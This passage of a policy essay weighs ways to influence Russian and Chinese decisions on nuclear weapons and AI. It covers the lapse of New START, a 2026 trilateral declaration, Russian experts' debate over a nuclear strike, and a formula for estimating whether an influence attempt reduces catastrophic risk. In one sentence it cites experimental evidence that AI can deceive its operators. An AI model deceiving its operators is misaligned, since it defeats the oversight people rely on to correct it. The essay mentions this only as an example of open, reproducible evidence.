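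Chinese influence also has limits. On 21 March 2023 Xi and Putin signed a joint statement that nuclear powers should not station nuclear weapons abroad. Four days later Putin announced that Russia would put tactical nuclear weapons in Belarus. UATV's *Blinken* reports that Blinken saw a possible second case of American information leading China to restrain Russia, this time over a suspected Russian plan to put a nuclear weapon in orbit, where it could destroy satellites. But China abstained when Russia vetoed a UN resolution on such weapons in April 2024, so any Chinese pressure on Russia was not public.

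### What New START limited and how inspectors checked it

New START, signed in 2010, allowed Russia and the United States 1,550 deployed warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Satellite images show silos, submarines and bombers, but not how many warheads each missile carries. Many missiles have room for more, and if Russia added one warhead to each of 400 missiles, it could exceed the limit by about a quarter with no change visible from space.

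Each country therefore allowed the other up to 18 inspections a year. At a missile base, the hosts declared how many warheads each missile carried, and the inspectors picked one missile to check. The hosts then opened it with the warheads covered, so the inspectors could count them without seeing their design. The two governments also exchanged full data twice a year, notified each other when they moved or converted weapons, and promised not to interfere with each other's satellites.

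The treaty did not cover warheads in storage or any tactical weapons, of which Russia has many more than the United States. It also left out some new Russian weapons, such as a nuclear-powered torpedo.

New START inspections stopped in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed (Isachenkov 2026, *Russia says it will stick to New START's nuclear arms limits*). In August 2022 Russia refused to let them restart, complaining that Western sanctions and travel restrictions would keep its inspectors from reaching American bases.

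### How Russia tied the treaty to Ukraine

When Putin suspended Russia's part in New START in February 2023, he said Russia could not let Americans inspect its nuclear sites while Washington and its allies openly wanted Russia's defeat in Ukraine. He also accused the West of helping Ukraine attack Russian bomber bases, which American inspectors were entitled to visit under the treaty. He may have had other motives, but this was a real example of the security risk that Coe and Vaynman see in inspections.

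Putin added that before returning to the treaty, Russia would need to know how British and French nuclear weapons would be taken into account. Russian diplomats said the suspension could end if Washington gave up its hostile policy. But Russia promised to keep to the treaty's numerical limits.

This linkage failed as an attempt to influence the United States. The Biden administration kept arming Ukraine and stopped sending Russia treaty data on US forces. Both countries then knew less about each other's forces. In January 2025 the State Department reported that Russia had probably been close to the warhead limit for much of the previous year and might have gone slightly over it at times. Inspections and full data exchanges would have allowed a more precise estimate.

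Putin then partly dropped the linkage. On 22 September 2025 he proposed that both countries keep to the central limits for one year after the treaty expired, although the United States was still helping Ukraine fight the war. The offer did not bring back inspections. Its terms suited Putin because they would have restrained the United States from adding warheads to its missiles and reopening the missile tubes it had closed on its submarines, at a time when Russia was already spending heavily on the war. They also would not have limited Russia's tactical and newest weapons.

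According to *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026), Trump first called the proposal a good idea, but the United States never formally replied. New START expired on 5 February 2026, and that day Trump wrote that he wanted a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty" instead. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms-control official, explained why the next day in Geneva. He said that Russia's lead in tactical weapons, which New START did not cover, was an "intolerable disadvantage" for the United States, and that a new agreement would also have to deal with China's growing arsenal.

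These criticisms of the treaty are fair, but a one-year freeze would not have stopped anyone from negotiating a better one. A stronger objection is that Russia could have cheated on the freeze without inspectors to count its warheads. But refusing the freeze gave up Russia's promise without adding any way to check its warheads. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American team that negotiated New START, told the Senate that Russia could add warheads faster than the United States. Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026) also quotes her warning against having to face a rapid Russian buildup and China's at the same time. If she is right about the speed, the United States had more to gain from a freeze than Russia did.

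### What has replaced the treaty

Russia and the United States now have no legal limits on their long-range nuclear weapons. On 11 February 2026, Russian foreign minister Sergey Lavrov told parliament that Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did, which he expected it to do for the foreseeable future. American and Russian negotiators had reportedly discussed a six-month understanding in Abu Dhabi. But Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said he could hardly imagine an informal extension, and an American official said he knew of no such agreement.

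On the day New START expired, the US and Russian armed forces agreed to resume high-level talks, which had stopped in 2021. A 1988 agreement still requires each country to notify the other before it launches a long-range ballistic missile. Satellites can still monitor bases and submarines, but New START's ban on hiding weapons from them has ended.

Each side's restraint now depends on its guess about what the other is doing. If Russian generals believe the United States has secretly added warheads, they have a reason to do the same, and they can no longer inspect American missiles to check. Lavrov's statement is better than nothing, but he could easily withdraw it.

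Moscow has sent mixed signals about whether it wants a new treaty. In August Kommersant (2026), a Russian newspaper, reported that there was no dialogue on the subject and that Moscow saw no point in making new proposals for now. On 20 October Peskov said the two countries should resume talks on strategic stability. The same day Sergei Ryabkov, the deputy foreign minister responsible for arms control, said he saw no basis for talks, according to the state news agency RIA Novosti (2026). Peskov and Ryabkov may have been coordinating, with one showing goodwill and the other seeking larger concessions.

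Russia also uses the unaccepted offer to blame Washington. Sputnik's *CSTO Regret That Russia's Idea to Keep Status Quo of New START* (2026) reported that in November Russia's military allies joined it in regretting that the United States had not accepted. RIA Novosti reported that on 1 October Putin said the United States, not Russia, had abandoned the agreements that held back the arms race. The United States did abandon several earlier treaties, but Putin ended the inspections that would now show whether he is keeping his promise.

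### The Shenzhen declaration

Putin, Xi and Trump issued a joint declaration at their Shenzhen summit on 19 November 2026, which lasted about 90 minutes. Only the last of its four points is about nuclear weapons. There the leaders repeat that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and say that their countries "will conduct a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" and on preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. The full text, which Xinhua published, gives no date for this dialogue, includes no weapons limits or inspections, and does not mention Ukraine.

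The words about nuclear war come from a 1985 statement by Reagan and Gorbachev, and Putin had already signed them in January 2022. Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, compares the promised dialogue, which has no venue or agenda, with the 1987 summit, where Reagan and Gorbachev welcomed an agreement to set up nuclear risk reduction centres in both capitals. The comparison is a little harsh for a first meeting of three leaders, but it shows how much more specific such statements can be.

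Trump had wanted more than the declaration, and told the meeting that the three largest nuclear powers were well placed to discuss having fewer weapons, according to Open Magazine's *‘A nuclear war cannot be won’* (2026). Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that China has consistently rejected talks on three-way reductions because its arsenal is much smaller than the American and Russian ones. Putin said at his press conference that the declaration set no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply with it.

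A more concrete measure, restricting AI in nuclear arsenals, had seemed possible before the summit, but the declaration does not mention AI. A week earlier, The Moscow Times' *Russia, China and U.S. in Talks to Curb AI Use* (2026), citing the *South China Morning Post*, reported that the three countries were discussing a joint commitment to such restrictions. Negotiators had taken up the subject after largely setting aside harder ones, including Ukraine. Biden and Xi had made a similar pledge in 2024, so only Russia's commitment would have been new. It would have mattered because Russia inherited Perimeter, a partly automatic system designed to pass on a launch order if an attack killed the country's leaders.

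The day after the summit, Ryabkov lowered expectations further. He told reporters that the meeting could become a starting point, but that there were no grounds to expect formal arms-control talks soon, either with the United States alone or among all three countries (RIA Novosti). He also said it would be rash to reduce security to nuclear weapons when new kinds of weapons were appearing (Kommersant). This suggests that Russia will make demands about other weapons in any talks, probably including missile defences.

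The declaration is therefore weak evidence that anyone has moved Russia. Putin repeated a sentence he had signed before, promised talks without setting a date, and got a summit with the world's two most powerful leaders while his war continued.

### Russian experts against a nuclear strike

In June 2023 Sergei Karaganov, a prominent Russian foreign-policy scholar, argued in an article that Russia should be ready to strike several European countries with nuclear weapons to make the West stop supporting Ukraine. He thought the United States would not retaliate, because no sane American president would risk Boston for Poznań. Some of the clearest arguments against using nuclear weapons in the war have also come from inside Russia.

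Other Russian specialists replied within days. Alexei Arbatov, Konstantin Bogdanov and Dmitry Stefanovich, who all worked at a leading state research institute in Moscow, wrote in *Kommersant* that nuclear war was a bad way to solve problems. Ivan Timofeev, who heads a think tank close to the Foreign Ministry, rejected the idea of a preventive strike. In July, members of the Council on Foreign and Defence Policy, of which Karaganov is honorary chairman, signed a statement condemning calls to start a nuclear war.

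Karaganov had some support. Dmitri Trenin, the former head of the Carnegie Moscow Center, argued that Russia needed to make the West fear nuclear weapons again. Trenin had years of contact with Western experts, which suggests that such contact does not necessarily make someone favour restraint.

The critics could speak openly because they were not criticising the war. Doing so could have sent them to prison. Their view on using nuclear weapons was also closer to Putin's stated position than Karaganov's was. In October 2023 Karaganov asked Putin at a public forum whether Russia should lower its threshold for nuclear use, and Putin answered that he saw no need. A year later he lowered it, at least on paper. Russia's new nuclear doctrine of November 2024 allows a nuclear response to a conventional attack that critically threatens its sovereignty or territory, whereas the previous version required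 a threat to the state's existence. The new doctrine also treats an attack by a non-nuclear country with a nuclear power's support as a joint attack by both.

The experts lost the argument over the doctrine, although Russia has not carried out the kind of strike Karaganov proposed. Nobody outside the Kremlin knows whether their articles affected either outcome. Any official who read the Russian press could at least see from the experts' public replies that the country's specialists disagreed about a strike.

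International expert groups had even less visible effect. The Deep Cuts Commission's *New START's Expiration and the Need for Continued Nuclear Restraint* called on the United States and Russia to keep the treaty's limits and resume talks. The commission grew out of cooperation among German, American and Russian institutes, so it is the kind of network that helped in the 1980s. But Putin had made his offer on the limits more than four months earlier, and it was the US government that still needed persuading on them.

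### Which methods have had a visible effect

Reciprocal limits have the best record. After suspending New START, Russia said it would keep to the treaty's limits, and American officials thought it broadly did. It offered to continue when the treaty expired. Both times, its promise depended on what the United States did. American restraint was probably one reason for Russia's restraint. It is much less certain that Russia would otherwise have deployed many more warheads, since the war was already straining its budget.

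The warnings of 2022 probably gave Putin some additional reason not to use a nuclear weapon, and the messages from China and India may have mattered as much as the American ones (moderate confidence). Confidence that the warnings prevented a strike should be low, because there is no good evidence that Putin came close to ordering one.

Broader Western pressure over Ukraine has not visibly made Russian nuclear policy more cautious. Sanctions may have slowed the modernisation of Russia's nuclear forces, which is a form of denial. But Putin cited Western support for Ukraine, and open talk of defeating Russia, as his reason for keeping inspectors out. He might have found another reason, so it is only fairly likely that this support led to the loss of inspections. Governments that support Ukraine can reasonably think that what their support achieved was worth that loss.

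Unlike in the Soviet period, contact between scientists has had no visible effect on Moscow since 2022. It might have had a hidden one, since Arbatov and others spent decades in such meetings before they argued against a nuclear strike. But Putin has shown no sign of looking for new ideas as Gorbachev did, and he has made it dangerous for Russian scientists to bring him any from abroad. No government has seriously tried to remove Putin, so the war years offer no direct test of regime change.

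Sceptics can fairly say that outsiders have not obtained any nuclear concession that Putin clearly disliked. Every restraint he has shown also suited Russia. If the United States deployed more than 1,550 strategic warheads, that would be a harder test of whether American restraint holds Russia back. If Russia then quickly added warheads too, the old limits had probably been restraining it, but if it didn't, a lack of money or need would be a better explanation.

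## How to judge whether an attempt at influence is worth making

Past cases show which methods have sometimes worked, but a funder or an official has to decide on a particular attempt before knowing how it will turn out. Before deciding, it helps to write down which decision the attempt should change, who makes that decision, how the attempt would affect it, how much the change would reduce the risk of catastrophe, and how the attempt could backfire.

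Many proposals don't specify which decision they aim to change. "Making China take AI risk seriously" is too vague, but a proposal could aim to influence whether China's AI law makes companies test their models before using them internally, which the law's drafters will have to decide. Identifying who makes the decision can also rule out a method. Putin would make any decision to use nuclear weapons, so a campaign to change Russian public opinion could hardly affect it during a crisis. It also matters how the attempt is supposed to change the decision, because changing a leader's beliefs takes different people and evidence from changing his incentives, options or hold on office.

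### The expected change in risk

Suppose an attempt has a chance a of reaching the decision-maker and, if it does, a chance c of changing the decision, which would cut the risk of catastrophe by r. It also has a chance b of backfiring and adding h to the risk. The expected change in risk is then

bh − acr

A negative result means that the attempt makes catastrophe less likely on average.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an attempt has a 20% chance of reaching the decision-maker and a 5% chance of changing the decision once it does, and that the change would cut the risk by 0.5 percentage points. The expected benefit is 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.5, or 0.005 points. If there is also a 2% chance of a backfire that adds 0.3 points, the expected harm is 0.006 points, so the attempt does more harm than good. Halving the chance of a backfire lowers the expected harm to 0.003 points, for a net benefit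 of 0.002 points. To gain as much through better access, the organisers would have to raise their chance of reaching the decision-maker from 20% to 32%, which may be harder than making the attempt safer.

The estimated chance of success should include only the difference that the attempt makes. If a government has a 60% chance of adopting a rule anyway and a 65% chance after hearing the argument for it, the attempt adds 5 percentage points. The cut in risk also depends on how long the new policy lasts. A policy that lowers the yearly risk from 0.2% to 0.15% cuts the risk over ten years from 1.98% to 1.49%, or by about half a percentage point. If a new leader drops the policy after two years, the cut is only about 0.1 percentage points.

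These changes are tiny, but if the catastrophe would kill five billion people, a cut of 0.002 percentage points saves 100,000 lives on average. The stakes are just as large if the attempt backfires, so a very small chance of success isn't enough to justify trying. The version with a 2% chance of backfiring would lead to 50,000 more deaths on average. High stakes are a reason to judge carefully whether an attempt would do more good than harm.

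The inputs are also guesses. In this example the attempt breaks even when the chance of a backfire is about 1.7%, and nobody can tell a 1% chance of alarming the Chinese leadership from a 2% chance. If each of the five original inputs could be half or double the guess, the result could be anything from a cut of 0.039 points to an increase of 0.023 points. To be worth making even under the worst combination of such errors, an attempt would need an expected benefit more than 32 times its expected harm. That standard is too strict, because the errors seldom all lean in the same direction, but a small calculated advantage is still very weak evidence that an attempt is worth making. The calculation is most useful for finding which guess affects the result most, so that someone can check it or change the plan.

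### Why forecasts about closed states go wrong

On 19 September 1962, the CIA's Board of National Estimates judged that the Soviet Union was unlikely to put missiles in Cuba. Less than a month later, American aircraft photographed Soviet missiles there. The analysts had reasoned that missiles might provoke an American invasion, which would defeat the Soviet aim of protecting Cuba. But Khrushchev expected that the United States would not dare to invade once the missiles were ready to fire. Smith (2007), in *The Perils of Analysis*, finds that the analysts had imagined a Soviet leader who was essentially "a Russian-speaking Western rational actor". They assumed that Moscow knew how angry Americans were about Cuba's revolution, and apparently nobody checked. If someone had, Washington might have told Moscow directly about that anger.

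Sherman Kent, who led the board, defended the estimate in 1964. He suggested that Soviet leaders might have thought American resolve was weakening. But Smith notes that Khrushchev saw the United States as aggressive and feared losing Cuba to an invasion. So Kent was still misreading Khrushchev two years later, even though he knew by then what had happened.

Soviet leaders also assumed that others thought as they did. When President Nixon publicly gave up biological weapons, they took it for a trick and continued their own programme, according to Founders Pledge's *How philanthropists can help slow the race to dangerous AI*. An American who expected Nixon's example to reassure Moscow would have been wrong. Heuer (1999), in *Improving Intelligence Analysis*, advises analysts not to fill gaps in their knowledge by assuming that another government will act as Americans would. For someone planning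 an attempt at influence, this means asking people who have worked in the Chinese or Russian system what officials there would suspect.

Even specialists may not know how a government will respond to an attempt at influence. The psychologist Philip Tetlock began studying expert judgement in the 1980s, when American liberals and conservatives disagreed about how the Soviet Union would respond to different policies. Tetlock (2012), in *How to Win at Forecasting*, recalls that nobody predicted the direction Gorbachev took, but that afterwards virtually everybody had a compelling explanation for it. According to *Ignore confident forecasters* (Brand, 2007), conservatives had been sure that the Soviet Union was permanent, and liberals had been sure that Reagan was dangerous. People who can fit any outcome into their existing theory learn nothing from being wrong. For example, those who believed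 in pressure could say that Reagan had forced the reforms, and those who believed in contact could credit the physicists.

Berkowitz argues in *U.S. Intelligence Estimates of the Soviet Collapse* that American intelligence did much better than most people think, and that it detected the Soviet economic slowdown. But it is easier to detect an economic trend than to predict how a new leader will respond to it.

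Tetlock went on to collect 28,000 predictions from 284 experts. The University of Pennsylvania's *Defining and Assessing Good Judgment*, his summary of the work, reports that the predictions were often only slightly more accurate than chance and usually less accurate than simple rules that extended past trends. Experts struggled to beat such rules on subjects including changes of leader and of policy, which anyone attempting influence most needs to predict. Experts did better on a slower-moving subject. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that looked up to 25 years ahead, and found that specialists beat other forecasters at judging which countries would get nuclear weapons. The samples were small, but the result makes sense, because a bomb programme develops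 much more slowly than a leader can change his mind.

A convincing explanation is a poor guide to who will forecast well, because skill at explaining events correlates only weakly with accuracy, according to Tetlock (2015). Long experience can even get in the way. John McLaughlin, a former deputy director of the CIA, observed that the analysts who were quickest to see that East Germany was falling apart were new to the subject, while the veterans were the slowest (Edge, 2015). Training and practice do help, though. In a forecasting tournament that an American intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015, simple exercises made people's probability estimates more accurate.

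Counting only successes is another source of error. If 50 groups each run a project with a 2% chance of changing a policy, there is a 64% chance that at least one succeeds. Any group that succeeds will write articles about its method, and the others will probably write nothing. Researchers at the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS), a Dutch think tank, complain that nobody systematically records which governments tried to influence which others, how, and with what result. They imply that even an official audit of what NATO enlargement achieved would be hard to find.

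Supporters also credit attempts at influence with outcomes that would have happened anyway. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on charitable giving, writes that the Pugwash meetings "led to" treaties, including the ABM Treaty. Even von Hippel, who took part in the scientists' later contacts, credits the meetings with less. A funder who accepts the stronger claim will overestimate the value of the next meeting.

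People make these errors even when they try not to. The CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence describes experiments in which psychologists warned people about hindsight bias and urged them to avoid it, but they could not. A written record works better than memory, so before a project starts, the organisers can write down how likely the decision is to change within two years, with and without the project, and ask someone with no stake in the project to do the same. Only one of those two futures will happen, so a single project proves little, but a funder with thirty projects could see whether its forecasts were too hopeful.

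### How the other side responds

A government that notices an attempt to influence it will respond, the outsider will respond to that, and other countries may join in. *Putting it together by bringing ‘influence’ back in* (De Spiegeleire, Harmash and colleagues, 2022), an HCSS report for the Dutch government, examines such effects. It came out in February 2022, the month of the full invasion of Ukraine, and sorts Putin's public statements by how he judged Western and European actions towards Russia. Putin called most of these actions ineffective, especially military and political ones. He spoke better of diplomacy and of arrangements that gave Russia a part in decisions, such as the NATO-Russia Council. The report concludes that Russia tends to treat any military pressure as a direct threat, which makes retaliation likely.

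The researchers warn against taking these statements at face value. A leader who wants sanctions lifted will say that they do not work. The researchers' own preference for softer methods comes from scores that six team members gave, and softer methods did not always score better in a future where Putin's system lasts. They also rated economic ties as Europe's most promising means of influence. Within months, Russia was cutting gas supplies to European countries to weaken their support for Ukraine, so the ties also gave Russia a way to influence Europe.

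No one can predict the reactions to an attempt at influence very far ahead, but one can usually name the first two. If American researchers publicly praise a Chinese scientist for standing up for AI safety, officials may stop asking for his advice, and the researchers will then have lost the person their attempt depended on.

Attempts at influence can endanger the local experts who take part. Founders Pledge lists spying by participants and arrests on false charges among the dangers of unofficial dialogue. It suggests meeting in third countries and briefing everyone beforehand on what is safe to share. Meeting in a third country protects an American from arrest in Moscow, but Russian participants could still be arrested when they return home. The expected-risk formula leaves this danger out, because a physicist's prison sentence hardly changes the risk of a global catastrophe. The danger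 is better treated as a limit on what organisers may do than as a small harm to weigh against billions of lives. Organisers should tell local experts everything they know about the danger, let them refuse without penalty, and call off a meeting if its value depends on someone taking a risk he does not understand.

### Outreach that is hard to undo

Some mistakes also spoil later attempts. 80,000 Hours' 2018 career guide, *Improving China-Western coordination on global catastrophic risks*, explains why the charity decided against broad outreach in China. The charity's early publicity in Britain and the United States had led many people to believe that it mainly advised earning money to give away, and years of corrections had not changed their minds. In China, an organisation also risks being blacklisted by the government, which the guide calls a nearly irreversible setback.

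Translation also caused problems. The first Chinese name for effective altruism suggested great self-sacrifice, sounded foreign, and could be mistaken for a political ideology, which might worry the government. One possible phrase for "existential risk" differed by one character from the name of a computer game. The guide recommends building a few strong relationships with Chinese experts instead. It suggests that anyone who does write for Chinese readers might quote Mozi, who taught concern for all people around 400 BCE, rather than a modern Western philosopher.

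The formula can include this kind of harm. Suppose an organisation could make ten more attempts, each of which would cut the risk by 0.002 points. Being blacklisted would prevent all ten, losing a total reduction of 0.02 points. A project that would cut the risk by 0.002 points is therefore not worth doing if it has more than a 10% chance of getting the organisation blacklisted.

Waiting also has drawbacks, especially if AI is advancing quickly. Part of the guide's advice is out of date, since the Communist Party's journal now publishes warnings about human survival and outsiders no longer need to invent the vocabulary for discussing it. But the advice to prefer a private conversation to a public campaign still holds, because an outsider can apologise and try again if a conversation goes badly.

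### When a leader leaves

Xi is 73 and Putin is 74. If each had an 8% chance (an invented figure) of leaving office in any given year, the chance that a particular one of them would be gone is 34% within five years and 57% within ten. Tetlock and colleagues note that people tend to underestimate how quickly such yearly chances add up. Experts are poor at predicting when a particular leader will go, so outsiders have to be ready without knowing the date.

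The United States had no plan for Joseph Stalin's death in March 1953, even though experts had talked about it for years, as President Eisenhower complained. The new Soviet leaders soon changed course, and the Korean War ended in an armistice that July. Gorbachev also moved quickly, stopping nuclear tests within five months of taking power. But a succession does not always help. Relations with the United States got worse after Yuri Andropov replaced Brezhnev in 1982.

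New leaders may be more open to change because they can blame existing policies on someone else. They may also need to look tough while they secure their position, which makes public demands from abroad unhelpful. The best preparation is to maintain contact between experts likely to outlast the current leader, and to have a short proposal ready that a new government could adopt quickly and present as its own. Founders Pledge lists continuity as a benefit of unofficial dialogue, which can keep work going when a change of leader interrupts official talks.

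Cultivating a possible successor is much riskier. In Moscow or Beijing, being known as the foreigners' favourite could end a career, and the current ruler would reasonably see such contact as a plot to replace him.

### Open persuasion and covert manipulation

An attempt at influence that would reduce risk may still be wrong because it manipulates people. Open persuasion gives people reasons they can examine and reject, while manipulation bypasses their judgement, for example with forged evidence or a local commentator whom a foreigner secretly pays. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the attempt would still work if its target knew who was behind it and why. The secretly paid commentator usually fails this test, but a scientist's experimental evidence that AI can deceive its operators passes because anyone can repeat the experiment.

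Confidential talks can be honest. Kennedy didn't tell the public that he had promised to remove missiles from Turkey, but Khrushchev knew exactly what the offer was and who was making it.

Another test is whether one would accept the same act from the other side. Most Americans would probably not object if a Chinese foundation openly paid for scientists from both countries to discuss AI accidents. They did object in 2024, when prosecutors accused two employees of RT, a Russian state broadcaster, of secretly sending almost $10 million to a Tennessee company that paid American commentators. De Spiegeleire and colleagues name Russian social media personalities among the promising targets for European influence, but warn that trying to use them as instruments would more than likely fail or backfire. A European who approved of secretly influencing them would have trouble explaining what was wrong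 with the Russian scheme.

A defender of covert methods can answer that a Russian can argue for his government's views in the American press, while an American who wants to reach Russians has to get past censors. That is a fair reason to help Russians read banned news, as long as the helpers do not disguise who wrote it. The defender has a better argument in an emergency, since few people would condemn a lie that would stop a nuclear strike. But such emergencies are rare, and a lie that comes out makes later warnings less believable. When the CIA placed agents among the weapons inspectors in Iraq, it gave every closed state a reason to distrust inspectors.

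Private groups also have to consider that nobody elected them to conduct foreign policy and that a backfire could harm people who never agreed to the risk. Founders Pledge asks how to prevent unofficial talks from accidentally undercutting official ones. Telling the relevant governments about a meeting is a reasonable minimum, and makes it look less like a conspiracy.

### Two attempts compared

The method gives quite different results for a meeting of American and Chinese AI safety scientists than for a request that a third country warn Russia against using nuclear weapons.

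| | Meeting of scientists | Warning through a third state |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Whether China's AI law requires tests for dangerous abilities before internal use | Whether to use a nuclear weapon in a crisis |
| Who makes it | Drafters in several agencies and the party leaders above them | Putin |
| Route | Beliefs, through Chinese scientists | Incentives, through a government he needs |
| Main ways to backfire | Participants leak methods, make their governments race harder, or get into trouble at home | The request shows fear, the third state demands a price, or the message changes on the way |

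A meeting is cheap. Founders Pledge gave $100,000 to the Brookings dialogue on military AI and €115,000 for talks in Thailand on AI and biological weapons. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a meeting has a 10% chance of getting an idea to the drafters, that the idea raises the chance of a testing rule by 2 percentage points, and that the rule would cut the risk of catastrophe by 0.5 points. On average, the meeting would then cut the risk by 0.001 points. A 0.2% chance of a backfire that adds 0.3 points would raise the risk by 0.0006 points on average, leaving a net cut of 0.0004 points. If the catastrophe would kill five billion people, that cut would save 20,000 lives on average, at $5 a life for a $100,000 grant.

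Such good value for money should make a funder doubt the estimate's inputs. If the idea raised the chance of a rule by only 1 percentage point, the benefit would be 0.0005 points and the meeting would do slight harm on balance. How the organisers run the meeting therefore matters much more than its price.

People attempting influence can choose subjects that help safety without helping either side win. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which came out of a meeting of scientists from several countries, compares such work to the safety information that rival aircraft makers Boeing and Airbus share. The consensus is a research agenda, so someone would still have to turn it into a proposal that Chinese drafters could use.

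Founders Pledge argues that sharing information about each country's progress usually calms a race, because a government that knows little prepares for the worst. In the late 1950s American experts feared a large Soviet missile force, but a 1961 estimate found only four long-range missiles. If the rival is close to a breakthrough, however, sharing that news would speed up the race. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) points out that a state's assurances about how it would use advanced AI may not predict how it will behave once it has overwhelming power, though continued talks can show whether its aims are changing.

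A meeting of this kind is probably worth funding if Chinese scientists want it, both governments know about it, nobody brings details of the newest models, and one of the participants advises the people drafting the law. Without such an adviser, the meeting has almost no chance of affecting the law but still carries the risks. A funder should also ask what one more meeting would add to the dozen or so existing dialogues. Founders Pledge thinks too few of them include Americans from the political right, even though Republican administrations oversaw most of the important arms treaties. A meeting that included them might do more good in Washington than in Beijing.

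For the warning to Moscow, access is easy, because the leaders of China and India can speak to Putin whenever they choose. Suppose that in a crisis the chance of a Russian nuclear strike is 5%, that one strike in ten would lead to a global catastrophe, and that a warning from one of these leaders would lower the chance of a strike to 4%. The warning would then cut the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. If there is an even chance that the leader agrees to deliver it, asking cuts the risk by 0.05 points on average. A 5% chance of a backfire that adds 0.2 points raises the risk by 0.01 points on average, so the net cut is 0.04 points, a hundred times the net cut from the scientists' meeting.

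The result depends on the timing. In a calm month the chance of a strike might be 0.05%. If a warning again cut it by a fifth, asking would be worth only 0.0005 points, and with the same risk of a backfire it would do more harm than good. Frequent requests would also make the listener pay less attention, just as Kent said readers stop listening to intelligence analysts who raise too many false alarms.

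Governments used this method in 2022, though nobody can show that the messages changed Putin's mind. Weak evidence suggests it may become more useful. Of the 15 people who answered the HCSS survey, more expected China's and India's influence on Russia to grow than to shrink, and they expected American influence to decline. Eight of the 15 worked at HCSS, but Russia's dependence since then on Chinese goods and Indian oil purchases also suggests that China's and India's influence is growing.

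The request also passes the test of whether those making it would accept the same act from the other side. On 30 November 1950, President Truman told reporters that the United States was considering using the atomic bomb in Korea. The British prime minister, Clement Attlee, flew to Washington within days to urge restraint, and Truman received him as an ally with a legitimate concern.

Persuading China or India to warn Putin against a nuclear strike is mostly work for governments, because only they have the intelligence that would convince Beijing or Delhi that the danger is real. They can lower the risk of a backfire by agreeing on the message in advance. They should ask the third state to speak for its own interests and tell Putin what trade and support he would lose by launching a nuclear strike. If it only passes on Western fears, he may learn that his threats are working.
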